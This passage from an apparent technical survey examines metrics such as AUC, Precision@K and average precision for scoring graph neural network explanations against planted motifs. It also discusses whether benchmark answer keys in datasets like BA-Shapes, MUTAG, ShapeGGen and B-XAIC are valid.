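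Precision@K measures the accuracy of the list a user sees, but the researcher has to choose K. The usual choice is the size of the motif, but as Himmelhuber and colleagues object, this leaks part of the answer.

The number of edges kept matters a great deal. For nodes at the top of the house, GNNExplainer's recall rose from 0.65 with the top 6 edges to 0.98 with the top 20 from the same ranking. The longer list contains almost the whole house, but its precision is only about 0.29, since about 14 of its 20 edges don't belong.

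Leaking the size of the correct explanation can also distort comparisons between explainers. Funke and colleagues compared their method, ZORRO, which chooses how many nodes to include, with methods that score every node. To give those methods an advantage, they cut the scored lists at five nodes, the size of the house. ZORRO had the highest precision, at 0.95 against 0.89 for the best gradient method, but a lower accuracy, at 0.90 against 0.96. Funke and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to the leaked size. The precision figures aren't directly comparable either, because the reported sparsity implies that a typical explanation from this version of ZORRO had only about two nodes and missed most of the house.

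Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off by a grid search. If the search maximises agreement with the motif, it still needs known answers, though the cut-off no longer has to equal the motif's size. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) describes a rule that needs no known answer. In these GNNs, the nodes' contributions add up exactly to the model's output, so a user can keep the smallest set of nodes whose contributions together exceed a chosen fraction of that output. This wouldn't work for GNNExplainer, whose edge weights don't add up to the output.

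With a fixed K, the highest possible score also depends on the size of the motif. Suppose one molecule has a single nitro group, with two motif bonds, another has three nitro groups, with six, and K is 4. A perfect explainer gets a precision of 0.50 on the first molecule and 1.00 on the second, for an average of 0.75. Its recall is 1.00 on the first and 0.67 on the second. Dividing each score by its highest possible value would correct for this. Setting K to the number of motif bonds in each molecule would too, but it would give the explainer the exact size of every answer.

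Precision@K also ignores the order of edges within the top K and below it. With K = 6, a list with three motif edges at ranks 1 to 3 gets the same 0.50 as a list with them at ranks 4 to 6. In the 1,000-edge graph, Precision@6 is 0 whether the house's edges are at ranks 7 to 12 or at ranks 995 to 1,000, but AUC is 0.99 for the first ranking and 0 for the second.

### What both scores miss

AUC and Precision@K depend only on the order of the scores. If six house edges score 0.51 and the other 994 edges score 0.50, AUC, Precision@6 and AP are all 1. Yet the house receives only 0.6% of the total importance, about what it would get if all edges scored the same, and a graph with edges shaded by weight would look uniformly grey.

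One way to measure how widely an explanation spreads importance is entropy, which Funke and colleagues use. They divide each score by the total, so that the scores become shares $p_i$, and compute

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy is highest, at $\log n$, when all $n$ items have equal scores. On Cora, a network of scientific papers with 1,433 word features, GNNExplainer's feature scores had an average entropy of 7.27. The natural logarithm of 1,433 is also 7.27, so the scores were practically uniform. On the same GNN, ZORRO's scores had an entropy of 2.69 with its stricter setting, equivalent to about 15 equally weighted features. Cora has no ground-truth explanation, so we can't tell from these figures whether either method ranked the features correctly.

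Halving every edge score doesn't change entropy, but it halves Soft Sparsity, which is the average edge score. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports Soft Sparsity alongside AUC.

Calibration is a stricter requirement. Scores are calibrated as probabilities if, among all edges with a score near 0.8, about 80% belong to the motif. Himmelhuber and colleagues criticise ROC-AUC for ignoring calibration, because it measures only the ranking. The PR-AUC they propose also measures only the ranking. Taking the square root of every score between 0 and 1 would leave all the ranking metrics unchanged, but a score of 0.25 would become 0.50. Calibration matters to a user who keeps every edge scored above 0.5, because the values of the scores determine which edges are kept.

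Neither score measures whether the selected edges are connected. Suppose two explanations each contain four house edges and two wrong ones. In one, the wrong edges touch the house, and in the other they lie at the far end of the receptive field. Both have a Precision@6 of 0.67, although the first is one connected piece and much easier to read.

Some graphs have no motif, so the correct explanation is empty. AUC, recall and AP are undefined for these graphs because their formulas divide by the number of motif edges. Precision@K is 0 for every explainer, however sensible its output. Averaging AUC over the remaining graphs therefore won't reveal whether an explainer confidently highlights arbitrary atoms in molecules without a motif.

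In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark of GNNs whose weights they set by hand to detect chemical motifs. Following *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), they score explanations for molecules without the motif separately, by checking whether any node's score is an outlier. An explanation passes if every score lies between $Q_1 - 1.5(Q_3-Q_1)$ and $Q_3 + 1.5(Q_3-Q_1)$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the quartiles of the scores. The team also leaves out molecules that consist entirely of the motif when computing AUC, since those have no wrong nodes to compare with the right ones.

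The outlier test works poorly for some score distributions. An explainer that scores half the nodes 0 and the other half 1 passes, because the quartiles are 0 and 1 and the permitted range runs from −1.5 to 2.5. But if more than three quarters of the nodes have the same score, the quartiles are equal, and any other score fails, even one that differs by a millionth.

### The case for keeping AUC

AUC needs no cut-off, so a researcher can't choose one that favours a method or reveals the motif's size. Its chance level is always 0.5, whereas an average precision (AP) of 0.30 could be excellent on one graph and no better than random on another. This makes AUC easier to average over graphs with motifs of different sizes.

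Several statisticians and biologists have defended AUC against the criticism that imbalance makes it unreliable. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) argues that this criticism misinterprets how ROC and precision-recall curves differ. The example with 9,000 equally difficult edges supports this view, since AUC stayed at 0.98. In graph explanations, however, the extra edges are often far from the motif and easy to rank low, so they can raise AUC without improving the top of the list.

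McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter. They prove that swapping any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve more if the pair is near the top. The ten-edge ranking from the previous section had motif edges at ranks 1, 3 and 6. Moving the second from rank 3 to rank 2 raises AP by 0.11, while moving the third from rank 6 to rank 5 raises it by 0.03. Either change raises AUC by 1/21, or about 0.05.

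McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend AUC when nobody knows how people will use the scores, and the area under the precision-recall curve for retrieval, where only the top results count. They found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cite no source for it. They also reject the complaint that AUC values look too high, because a score used for comparison has to reward the right improvements, however high its values are.

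This last argument doesn't justify using AUC for explanations that people read. Reading an explanation is a retrieval task, and by McDermott and colleagues' own criterion, mistakes at the top should count for more. The shoulder nodes also show that AUC can change the ranking in a comparison as well as the scores.

The precision-recall area also has a weakness when researchers pool edges from many graphs. McDermott and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it favours improvements in groups where positives are more common. If each graph is a group, pooled average precision (AP) could mostly reward better explanations of graphs where the motif makes up a large share of the edges. Computing AP for each graph and averaging the results avoids this.

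An AUC comparison can also leave out explainers that don't rank edges. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) reports no AUC for PGM-Explainer, which supplies no edge weights, but gives its accuracy on BA-Shapes as 0.965, higher than PGExplainer's 0.932.

### Which score answers which question?

| Question | Suitable score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do motif edges generally rank above the others? | AUC | The number of edges ranked |
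| Will someone who sees K edges see the motif? | Precision@K and Recall@K | A K chosen without looking at the answer |
| Are the top ranks right, if nobody knows how many edges a user will view? | AP | Its chance level for each graph |
| Does an explainer that returns a subgraph return the right one? | Precision and recall, or F1 | The explainer's own choice of size |
| Is the importance concentrated on the motif? | Share of attribution on the motif | Scores whose size has a meaning |
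| Does the explainer avoid highlighting anything when there is no motif? | A separate test on graphs without the motif | A definition of an empty explanation |

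## Is the planted motif the right answer?

The scores described so far measure agreement with the declared answer, whether or not that answer is correct. According to Tortorella (2025), the usual evaluation starts with choosing or generating a dataset with ground-truth explanations. If those explanations include edges that the label doesn't depend on, or leave out a second pattern that predicts the label just as well, changing the metric won't correct the error.

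### Where the answers come from

| Origin of the answer | Examples | What the makers know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motif planted in a random graph | BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles, BA-2motifs | They assigned the label because of the motif | Whether part of the motif, or something else in the graph, predicts the label too |
| A generator with adjustable settings | ShapeGGen | The labelling rule and the size of the motifs | Whether a GNN follows the rule |
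| A chemical rule | Benzene, Fluoride-Carbonyl | A molecule has the label exactly when it contains the named groups | Whether a GNN needs every atom of a group |
| Expert belief | MUTAG | The result of a laboratory test | Whether the listed groups caused that result |

Some planted benchmarks deliberately contain a misleading pattern. In Spurious-Motif, the type of base graph also predicts the label during training. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, built a similar dataset, MixMotif, in which a setting controls how strongly each motif is associated with one type of base graph. They trained one GNN on a clean version and another on a biased version. Nobody knows the right explanation for the biased GNN, but a good one should expose the bias. PGExplainer gave nearly the same motif-shaped explanations for both GNNs. Scored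 against the motif, its explanations of the biased GNN would have rated highly even though that GNN had learned something besides the motif.

Chemical rules remove the doubt about the label. The Benzene dataset labels 12,000 molecules by whether they contain a benzene ring. Fluoride-Carbonyl has 8,671 molecules, and the positive ones contain both a fluoride and a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom). Agarwal and colleagues include both datasets in GraphXAI, their library of datasets, explainers and metrics. *B-XAIC Dataset* also uses real molecules with known rationales.

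### Which molecules and groups count in MUTAG?

Two datasets are called MUTAG. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *DT+GNN*, point out that several papers on explainers use that name for Mutagenicity, the collection of 4,337 molecules that Luo and colleagues used. The original MUTAG comes from a 1991 study of nitro compounds. Every molecule in it has a nitro group (NO₂), so the group can't separate the mutagenic molecules from the rest and isn't a valid answer for that dataset. Müller and colleagues reached 89% accuracy on the original MUTAG with a simple rule that counts how many neighbours the atoms have.

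Papers that use the larger dataset also differ on the answer. Luo and colleagues counted NO₂ and NH₂ as the answer and scored only mutagenic molecules. Müller and colleagues list other papers that count NO₂ alone. Agarwal and colleagues kept only the 1,768 molecules whose label matches the presence or absence of the groups they chose. Their text names five groups (amino, nitro, aliphatic halide, nitroso and azo), but their summary of the datasets lists only amino and nitro, and their definition of accuracy describes the answer as a carbon ring together with one of those two.

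These differences can change a score greatly. Suppose an explanation marks exactly the three atoms of a nitro group. Its Jaccard overlap is 1.00 if the answer is the nitro group and 0.33 if the answer also includes the six carbon atoms of the ring. Scores on "MUTAG" from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same molecules and the same answer.

Trimming the dataset makes the chosen groups predict the label perfectly, so the answer is at least consistent with the data. But it also discards 59% of the molecules, and the remaining ones are the ones the chemical theory easily explains.

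### Faber and colleagues' five objections

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) made the best-known case against these answers in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. They argue that the existing benchmarks are badly designed. Despite the title, they still recommend synthetic benchmarks with known answers, because they trust tests that delete parts of real graphs even less. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a critical review of explanation methods, summarises the pitfalls they identified.

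The planted motif can be the wrong answer when a GNN predicts a class by default. In BA-2motifs, a GNN only needs to recognise houses and can classify everything else as a ring. Müller, Faber, Wattenhofer and colleagues observed this directly with DT+GNN, a graph network built from decision trees whose rules a person can read. On BA-2motifs, its final rule was to predict "house" if at least five nodes were in a state that marks houses, and "ring" otherwise. The explanation they extracted for a ring graph gave high importance to only one of the ring's nodes. This explanation looks like a failure when scored against the whole ring, but the network had never learned to recognise rings.

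The motif may also contain more evidence than the GNN needs. In the binary tree of Tree-Cycles, only the root has exactly two neighbours, but most nodes in the six-node rings do. DT+GNN learned to recognise ring nodes by checking whether their neighbours have exactly two neighbours. It classified nodes after two layers, before any node could have received information from the whole ring. The right explanation for a ring node was therefore the two nodes two steps away, one in each direction. An explanation that scores these two nodes 1 and every other node 0 has an attribution AUC of only 0.67, because the other four ring nodes tie with everything outside the ring.

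Himmelhuber and colleagues found the same problem in BA-Shapes. They compared the GNN's predictions from the whole house with those from the triangle or square alone. For some house nodes, the triangle or the square was enough to give the right label, with an entropy about as low as for the whole house, meaning the GNN was about as certain. The full house was therefore a larger explanation than those nodes needed. An explainer that returned just the three edges of the triangle would have a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.75. With the four edges of the square, the AUC would be 0.83. One weakness of the experiment is that the GNN had never seen a free-standing triangle in training and may treat it differently from a triangle inside a larger graph.

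Faber and colleagues also object to answers that a trivial method can find, such as one that selects the nearest neighbours of the node being explained. In BA-Shapes, a house node is part of the answer, and the rest lies within two steps of it. A method that ignores the GNN and highlights whatever is close can therefore score well.

The remaining two pitfalls concern the GNN. If it classifies poorly, it may not be using the motif, and an explanation that leaves the motif out would then be correct. For example, a GNN that classifies a roof node as a base-graph node has probably missed the house, so we shouldn't expect an explanation of that mistake to show one. An accurate GNN can also have an architecture that forces it to use the rest of the graph. Suppose each node averages its neighbours' vectors. If a house node has two neighbours in the house and one in the base graph, a third of its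 average comes from outside the house. The outside node affects the computation, but it counts as wrong under the answer key.

### Infection, community and negative evidence

Faber and colleagues designed three benchmarks to avoid these pitfalls. Their names in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* are infection, community and saturation, and saturation is the negative-evidence benchmark. The names suggest tasks with a different kind of answer from a planted shape. If a label depends on a node's distance from the nearest infected node, the natural explanation is the path between them. If it depends on the node's community, the evidence is spread over many members of that community.

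Negative evidence counts against a class. Suppose a node is labelled "red" when it has more red neighbours than blue ones. Each blue neighbour of a "red" node is negative evidence, so a complete explanation has to include the blue neighbours, with the opposite sign from the red ones. Faber and colleagues used a one-layer GNN for this benchmark, so the complete explanation had to lie among the node's direct neighbours.

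According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, gradient-based methods had mixed results on these benchmarks. GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, which were designed for graphs, did poorly, and no method did well on all three. Ying and colleagues had reported a lead for GNNExplainer, but it did not carry over to problems designed with the pitfalls in mind.

The new benchmarks may not have avoided the weak-model pitfall entirely. *GraphFramEx* (2022) reports accuracies of 0.81 to 1.00 for the GNNs in this study, so at least one of them made many mistakes. But Müller and colleagues trained a standard GNN to an accuracy of 0.98 on the infection task and 1.00 on the negative-evidence task, so both can be learned almost perfectly.

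### When three perfect models have different reasons

Even a GNN that classifies every graph correctly may not use the motif. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained three kinds of graph network on BA-2motifs, and all three reached 100% accuracy. Two, GIN and GC, were ordinary GNNs with trained layers. The third, a graph echo state network (GESN), repeats one message-passing step with untrained weights.

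They found that a model can solve BA-2motifs by computing the average number of neighbours per node. A house has six edges and a five-node ring has five, so graphs with a house have one more edge. The average is exactly 2 in every ring graph and 2.08 in every house graph. A threshold between the two separates the classes perfectly without detecting either shape.

Fontanesi and colleagues then wrote a second answer key for a model that works this way. It contains all nodes with more than three neighbours, since these raise the average. They scored the same explanations from Integrated Gradients and CAM against both keys. CAM splits the network's output into contributions from individual nodes.

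| Network | Explainer | AUC, motif key | AUC, high-degree key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | Integrated Gradients | 0.776 | 1.000 |
| GESN | CAM | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.412 |
| GIN | CAM | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| GC | Integrated Gradients | 0.893 | 0.958 |
| GC | CAM | 0.843 | 0.965 |

The GESN's explanations match the second key perfectly with both explainers, and GIN's explanations match the motif better than the GESN's do. A researcher with only the motif key would have concluded that the explainers work worse on the GESN, although the explainers probably identified correctly what the GESN based its predictions on.

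Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the two trained GNNs rely more on the motif, but the GC results on this dataset suggest the opposite with both explainers. They also concede that Integrated Gradients may score nodes with many neighbours higher when node features carry no information, so its high scores on the second key are weaker evidence. The second key is also rough, because the random base graphs contain well-connected nodes in both classes. The experiment gives strong evidence that the motif isn't the only possible answer, but weaker evidence about which answer each network uses.

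### Can a generator supply better answers?

Agarwal and colleagues replied to these objections with ShapeGGen, a generator designed to avoid redundant answers, weak GNNs and trivial explanations. It starts with many copies of a motif, such as the house, and grows a small graph around each one by preferential attachment, as in BA-Shapes. It then joins the small graphs so that every node has between 1 and $K$ motifs in its immediate neighbourhood. A node's label is the number of these motifs minus one. The standard dataset, SG-Base, has 13,150 nodes and uses $K = 2$, so the GNN has to distinguish nodes with one neighbouring house from nodes with two.

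A researcher can change the shape of the motif, the size of the graph, the number of informative node features and whether linked nodes tend to have similar features. For each node, the generator returns separate answer keys for nodes, edges and features.

GraphXAI also handles graphs with several acceptable answers. If $\zeta$ is the set of acceptable answers and $M^p$ is the explanation, the score is

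$$\mathrm{GEA}(\zeta, M^p) = \max_{M \in \zeta} \mathrm{Jaccard}(M, M^p).$$

Suppose a molecule has two separate benzene rings and an explainer highlights one of them. Its Jaccard overlap is 0.50 against a single answer that contains both rings, but its best match is 1.00 if each ring is listed as a separate answer. An explainer that highlights both rings then scores 0.50 unless the list also includes the pair. A longer list of acceptable answers also raises the score expected by chance.

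Agarwal and colleagues ran eight explainers and took the top 25% of nodes from each. The table shows the average best-match Jaccard score for five of them.

| Explainer | SG-Base | Benzene | Fluoride-Carbonyl | MUTAG (trimmed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 0.148 | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| Plain gradient | 0.193 | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.022 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.291 | 0.005 | 0.085 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.129 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
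| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.169 | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.371 | 0.008 | 0.039 |

SubgraphX was the best of the eight explainers on SG-Base and Benzene but far worse than random on Fluoride-Carbonyl. On MUTAG, five of the eight scored below random, and only GradCAM was clearly above it. Success on a well-designed synthetic graph therefore didn't predict success on molecules.

The paper's best-known finding is that explainers fail when the ground-truth explanation is large, but this finding doesn't come from the overlap scores. It comes from a measure of how much the GNN's output changes when only the highlighted features are kept. The measure is

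$$1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(f(S) \,\|\, f(S'))},$$

where $f(S)$ is the output on the original input, $f(S')$ is the output on the masked one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The result is 0 when the output doesn't change and approaches 1 as the change grows. With houses as motifs, the average over the explainers was 0.75. With triangles, Agarwal and colleagues report explanations that were 60% less unfaithful.

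The fixed cut-off may account for part of this difference. From the sizes that Agarwal and colleagues list, houses make up about 45% of the nodes in SG-Base, and triangles make up about 25% in the dataset with triangles. If the receptive fields have similar proportions, the top 25% of nodes in even a perfect ranking can include all the triangle nodes but only about half of the house nodes.

ShapeGGen's answer key may also include the wrong nodes. A node's label depends only on motifs that touch its direct neighbours, but the key includes all motif nodes within the GNN's three-step receptive field. Suppose a node has one five-node house next to it and two more houses two or three steps away. Its label depends on the first house, but an explanation that highlights exactly that house matches only 5 of the 15 nodes in the key, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33.

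The generator also doesn't force the GNN to use the houses. In SG-Base, four of the eleven node features correlate with the label, so a GNN could classify many nodes from these features alone. It could also learn to detect two neighbouring houses and predict "one house" by default.

Despite such flaws, some evidence suggests that motif scores rank explainers sensibly. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared motif scores with a score based on whether an explanation is necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction. On BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and a variant of MUTAG, the two rankings of explainers had a strong positive correlation. The house motif could still be too large, because an oversized answer key can lower every explainer's score without changing their order. The comparison also covers only a few explainers on three datasets, and both scores could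 share a bias.

### Baselines that never look at the model

A baseline that ignores the trained GNN measures how easily someone could guess the answer from the graph alone. If an explainer scores no higher than this baseline, its score is not evidence that its explanations reveal anything about the GNN. The explainer may still be faithful to the GNN, but the benchmark can't show that.

Random scores are the simplest baseline. They are especially important for Jaccard and precision, which have no fixed chance level. In the GraphXAI table, GNNExplainer scores 0.102 on SG-Base, below the 0.148 for random nodes in the first row. Without that row, a reader might take 0.102 for a weak but real success.

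Random scores are too easy to beat when the answer surrounds the node being explained, so researchers should also use a baseline that ranks edges by their distance from that node, closest first. Suppose the node is the peak of a house, and a single edge attaches one bottom corner of the house to the base graph. With three layers and no noise edges nearby, the receptive field has seven edges: the six edges of the house and the link to the base graph. The two roof edges touch the peak, and the walls and the beam between them are one step away. The floor and the link are two steps away, so they tie for last. This ranking has an AUC of 5.5/6, or 0.92, and doesn't require a trained GNN.

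Personalized PageRank is a more sophisticated version of the same idea. A random walker starts at the explained node $v$, moves along edges at random, and jumps back to $v$ with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The score of each node is the long-run share of time the walker spends there. These scores form the vector $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\pi = \alpha e_v + (1-\alpha) P^\top \pi,$$

where $P$ contains the probabilities of moving between nodes and $e_v$ is 1 at $v$ and 0 elsewhere. A walker who starts inside a house tends to stay there, since only one or a few edges lead out.

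*GraphFramEx*, by Amara, Ying and colleagues, found that personalized PageRank outperformed the other methods compared on synthetic benchmarks, while gradient-based methods did better on tasks with complex graph structure. Because personalized PageRank does not use the GNN at all, high scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence that an explainer works.

The answer can also be trivial to find in graph classification, even though there is no explained node from which to measure distance. The ring graphs in BA-2motifs have an average of exactly two neighbours per node, so they have as many edges as nodes. If they are connected, this means that each contains exactly one cycle, the planted ring. A connected house graph has one more edge, and all its cycles lie inside the house. A short program that scores edges on a cycle 1 and all other edges 0 would then have an AUC of 1.00 on both classes.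 It would also do well on Tree-Cycles, where only noise edges can create further cycles.

A benchmark can also score the ground truth as if it were an explainer's output. *GInX-Eval* (2023) compares explainers with random scores, the ground truth, and an inverted ground truth that scores each edge as one minus its true value. The ground truth always matches itself perfectly, so including it is informative only in tests of the GNN's behaviour. A low score there suggests that the GNN doesn't use the motif or that the test is faulty.

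### When is a motif a valid answer?

A motif is a valid answer for a given GNN if it meets five conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Nothing else in the graph predicts the label as well | Train simple classifiers on edge counts, average degree and node features |
| Necessary | The label changes if any part of the motif is missing | Apply the labelling rule to graphs with an incomplete motif |
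| Sufficient | The motif fixes the label, whatever the rest of the graph looks like | Attach the same motif to many base graphs and apply the rule |
| Not trivially found | A method that ignores the GNN scores much lower than a perfect explanation | Run random, distance, PageRank and cycle baselines |
| Used by the model | The trained GNN bases its prediction on the motif | Test each trained GNN separately |

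A designer can't always meet the first three together. If the label is "contains a house" and a graph has two houses, each one is sufficient but neither is necessary, and the answer isn't unique. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) warns that a good explanation can look weak when it is compared with only one of several valid answers. Planting one motif per graph avoids this, and so does using the best-match score with a list of every acceptable answer. If a GNN can predict a class by default, a designer can give each class several possible motifs or leave the default class out of the score.

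The results for Fontanesi and colleagues' three networks suggest that the fifth condition depends on the GNN as well as the dataset. A benchmark's makers can therefore check the first four conditions once, but anyone who trains a new GNN on the benchmark has to check the fifth again.

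## What does it show when a model classifies well but its explanations score badly?

A GNN can label nearly every test graph correctly while the explanations of its predictions match the motif poorly. The explainer may be at fault, but the GNN may also have learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't the declared motif. The table shows the expected motif score for each combination.

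| | The explainer reports what the model uses | The explainer reports something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The model uses the motif** | High score | Low score, and the explainer is to blame |
| **The model uses a shortcut** | Low score, although the explanation is right | Low score, or a high one if the explainer finds the motif although the model ignores it |

Classification accuracy can be high in all four cases. A shortcut that predicts the label in the training graphs usually predicts it in the test graphs too, because both come from the same generator or database. Self-explainable GNNs can also classify accurately while returning irrelevant subgraphs.

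The score alone therefore doesn't prove that the explainer is good or bad. A GNN may also use part of the motif together with a shortcut, which puts it between the two rows.

### Early evidence from chemistry

*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) introduced attribution AUC and reported it beside the model AUC, the ordinary AUC of a model's predictions. The paper examines whether networks that predict which molecules bind to a protein also learn the reason for binding. Nobody knows the full reason for real proteins, so the researchers invented 16 rules, such as "a molecule binds if it contains a fluoride and a carbonyl group". Each rule combines up to four chemical groups with "and", "or" and "no".

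They built balanced datasets from molecules in ZINC12, a public database. For a rule with two groups, the dataset had equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only the first, only the second, and neither. Each combination had 1,200 molecules, and they held out about a tenth of these for testing. For every rule, they trained two kinds of GNN, a graph convolution network and a message-passing network, and explained both with Integrated Gradients.

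An atom that prevents binding should have a strongly negative score, so for groups preceded by "no" in a rule, McCloskey and colleagues reversed the sign of all scores before computing the AUC. If a molecule had several acceptable answers, they kept the highest AUC. The table gives five of the 16 rules.

| Rule | Graph convolution: model AUC | Attribution AUC | Message passing: model AUC | Attribution AUC |
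|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Unbranched alkane and no ether and primary amine and carbonyl | 0.996 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The graph convolution network's model AUC was at least 0.992 for every rule. Its attribution AUC averaged 0.98 for rules with one group, 0.84 for rules with two or three, and 0.72 for rules with four.

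To check whether Integrated Gradients simply works worse on complicated rules, McCloskey and colleagues edited atoms that its attributions had wrongly highlighted. One molecule contained an amine, an ether and a phenyl group, as its rule required, and the network gave it a binding probability of 0.97. They changed some wrongly highlighted ring atoms and put an extra carbon between those atoms and the amine. The molecule still satisfied the rule, but the probability fell to 0.20. In another molecule, the attributions fell on a carbonyl group that had no role in the rule. Changing the carbonyl's double bond to a single bond lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.018.

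They found at least one such edit for every rule without a high attribution AUC, and concluded that the networks had learned something other than the rules. They blame dataset bias. Chemists don't choose molecules at random, so some fragments tend to occur together, and balancing the groups named in a rule doesn't remove correlations with the other fragments.

The edits are good evidence that the networks used shortcuts, but weaker evidence that Integrated Gradients identified those shortcuts correctly. The paper gives examples instead of a success rate, and it doesn't compare them with similar edits to atoms that had low attributions. If those edits caused wrong predictions as often, the attributions would not have helped in choosing which atoms to edit.

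The widest gap between model AUC and attribution AUC came from a test on molecules collected for ADRB2, a receptor that responds to adrenaline. McCloskey and colleagues labelled a molecule as binding if it had a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged nitrogen. The model AUC was 1.0 and the attribution AUC was 0.11. The attributions consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen. When a molecule was edited so that it no longer satisfied the rule, the model still gave it a binding probability of 0.995, down from 0.999.

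An explainer could get an AUC of 0.11 by correctly reporting that a network relies on the nitrogen alone, which is a simpler explanation than a reversed ranking. The rule covers nine atoms: six in the ring, two in the chain, and the nitrogen. If the nitrogen ranks first and the other eight rank below every atom outside the rule, the AUC is 1/9, or 0.11.

Sundar and Colwell (2020) found a similar gap in models that are not GNNs (*Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening*). They trained naive Bayes, logistic regression and random forest models on four datasets they had built, each with 600 binding and 600 non-binding molecules and a rule that binding required three fragments. The input to each model was a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that records which small fragments a molecule contains.

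To explain a prediction, they searched for a small set of fingerprint entries that was enough to keep the predicted probability almost unchanged. An atom's score was the number of selected fragments that contained it. With $v_m$ for these scores and $v_R$ for a list with 1 for atoms in the rule and 0 for the rest, they measured agreement by cosine similarity,

$$\frac{v_m \cdot v_R}{\|v_m\|\,\|v_R\|},$$

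and normalised it by the value for the same model trained on random labels.

Many of the models had very high AUCs but much lower attribution scores. The two measures are on different scales, so the size of the gap means little on its own. The kinds of error are more informative. Logistic regression more often missed atoms that belonged to the rule, and random forests more often included atoms outside it.

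In the dataset where binding required benzene, an alkyne and a hydroxyl, benzene wasn't among the 20 features most correlated with binding. Benzene rings are common in drug-like molecules, so probably few non-binding molecules had the other two fragments but lacked benzene. A model could then ignore benzene and still classify most molecules correctly. Sundar and Colwell added non-binding molecules that contained two of the three required fragments, which makes it harder for a model to ignore the third. The explanations then missed fewer relevant atoms, but they still highlighted irrelevant ones, such as the ethers that often link alkynes to benzene rings.

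Sundar and Colwell also argue that if two accurate models give different attributions for a molecule that both classify correctly, at least one must be wrong. At least one attribution must differ from the binding rule, but each could still correctly describe the features its own model uses.

### B-XAIC: seven tasks on 50,000 molecules

*B-XAIC Dataset* tests explainers on a much larger collection of real molecules. It uses 50,000 molecules from the ChEMBL database, with about 35 atoms each on average, and labels each one for seven tasks. Three tasks are to detect boron, phosphorus and any halogen. Two more are to detect indoles, which consist of a benzene ring fused to a pyrrole ring, and PAINS patterns, which are structures that tend to cause false positives in drug screening. The last two are to determine whether the molecule has more than four rings and whether it has a ring of more than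 six atoms.

GIN, a GNN that adds up the vectors of neighbouring nodes, was the best classifier. The table shows its F1 scores in percent. The last column is the F1 score for always giving the more common answer, calculated from the share of positive molecules on the assumption that F1 is the average over both classes weighted by their size.

| Task | Positive molecules | Atoms in the answer | GIN's F1 | F1 for one constant answer |
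|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 2.2% | 4% | 99.96 | 96.7 |
| Phosphorus | 12.8% | 4% | 99.98 | 81.3 |
| Halogen | 56.5% | 6% | 99.94 | 40.7 |
| Indole | 36.9% | 31% | 98.32 | 48.8 |
| PAINS pattern | 32.9% | 34% | 92.90 | 53.9 |
| More than four rings | 30.1% | 64% | 99.62 | 57.6 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 5.5% | 50% | 92.98 | 91.8 |

B-XAIC scores an explanation with AUC when some atoms or bonds matter more than others. When none do, as in a molecule without boron, it applies its outlier test, which fails any explanation with an outlying score. Only about 1.5% of molecules in the two ring-related tasks qualify for the outlier test, because most molecules contain rings whatever their label. That leaves about 70 molecules per task in a test set of 5,000.

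The next table gives the average results for explanations of GIN. The last row follows from the definitions and covers the case where every atom or bond has the same score.

| Explainer | Atoms: AUC | Atoms: outlier test passed | Bonds: AUC | Bonds: outlier test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
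| Shapley value sampling | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Deconvolution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GraphMask | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| PGExplainer | none | none | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Uniform scores | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

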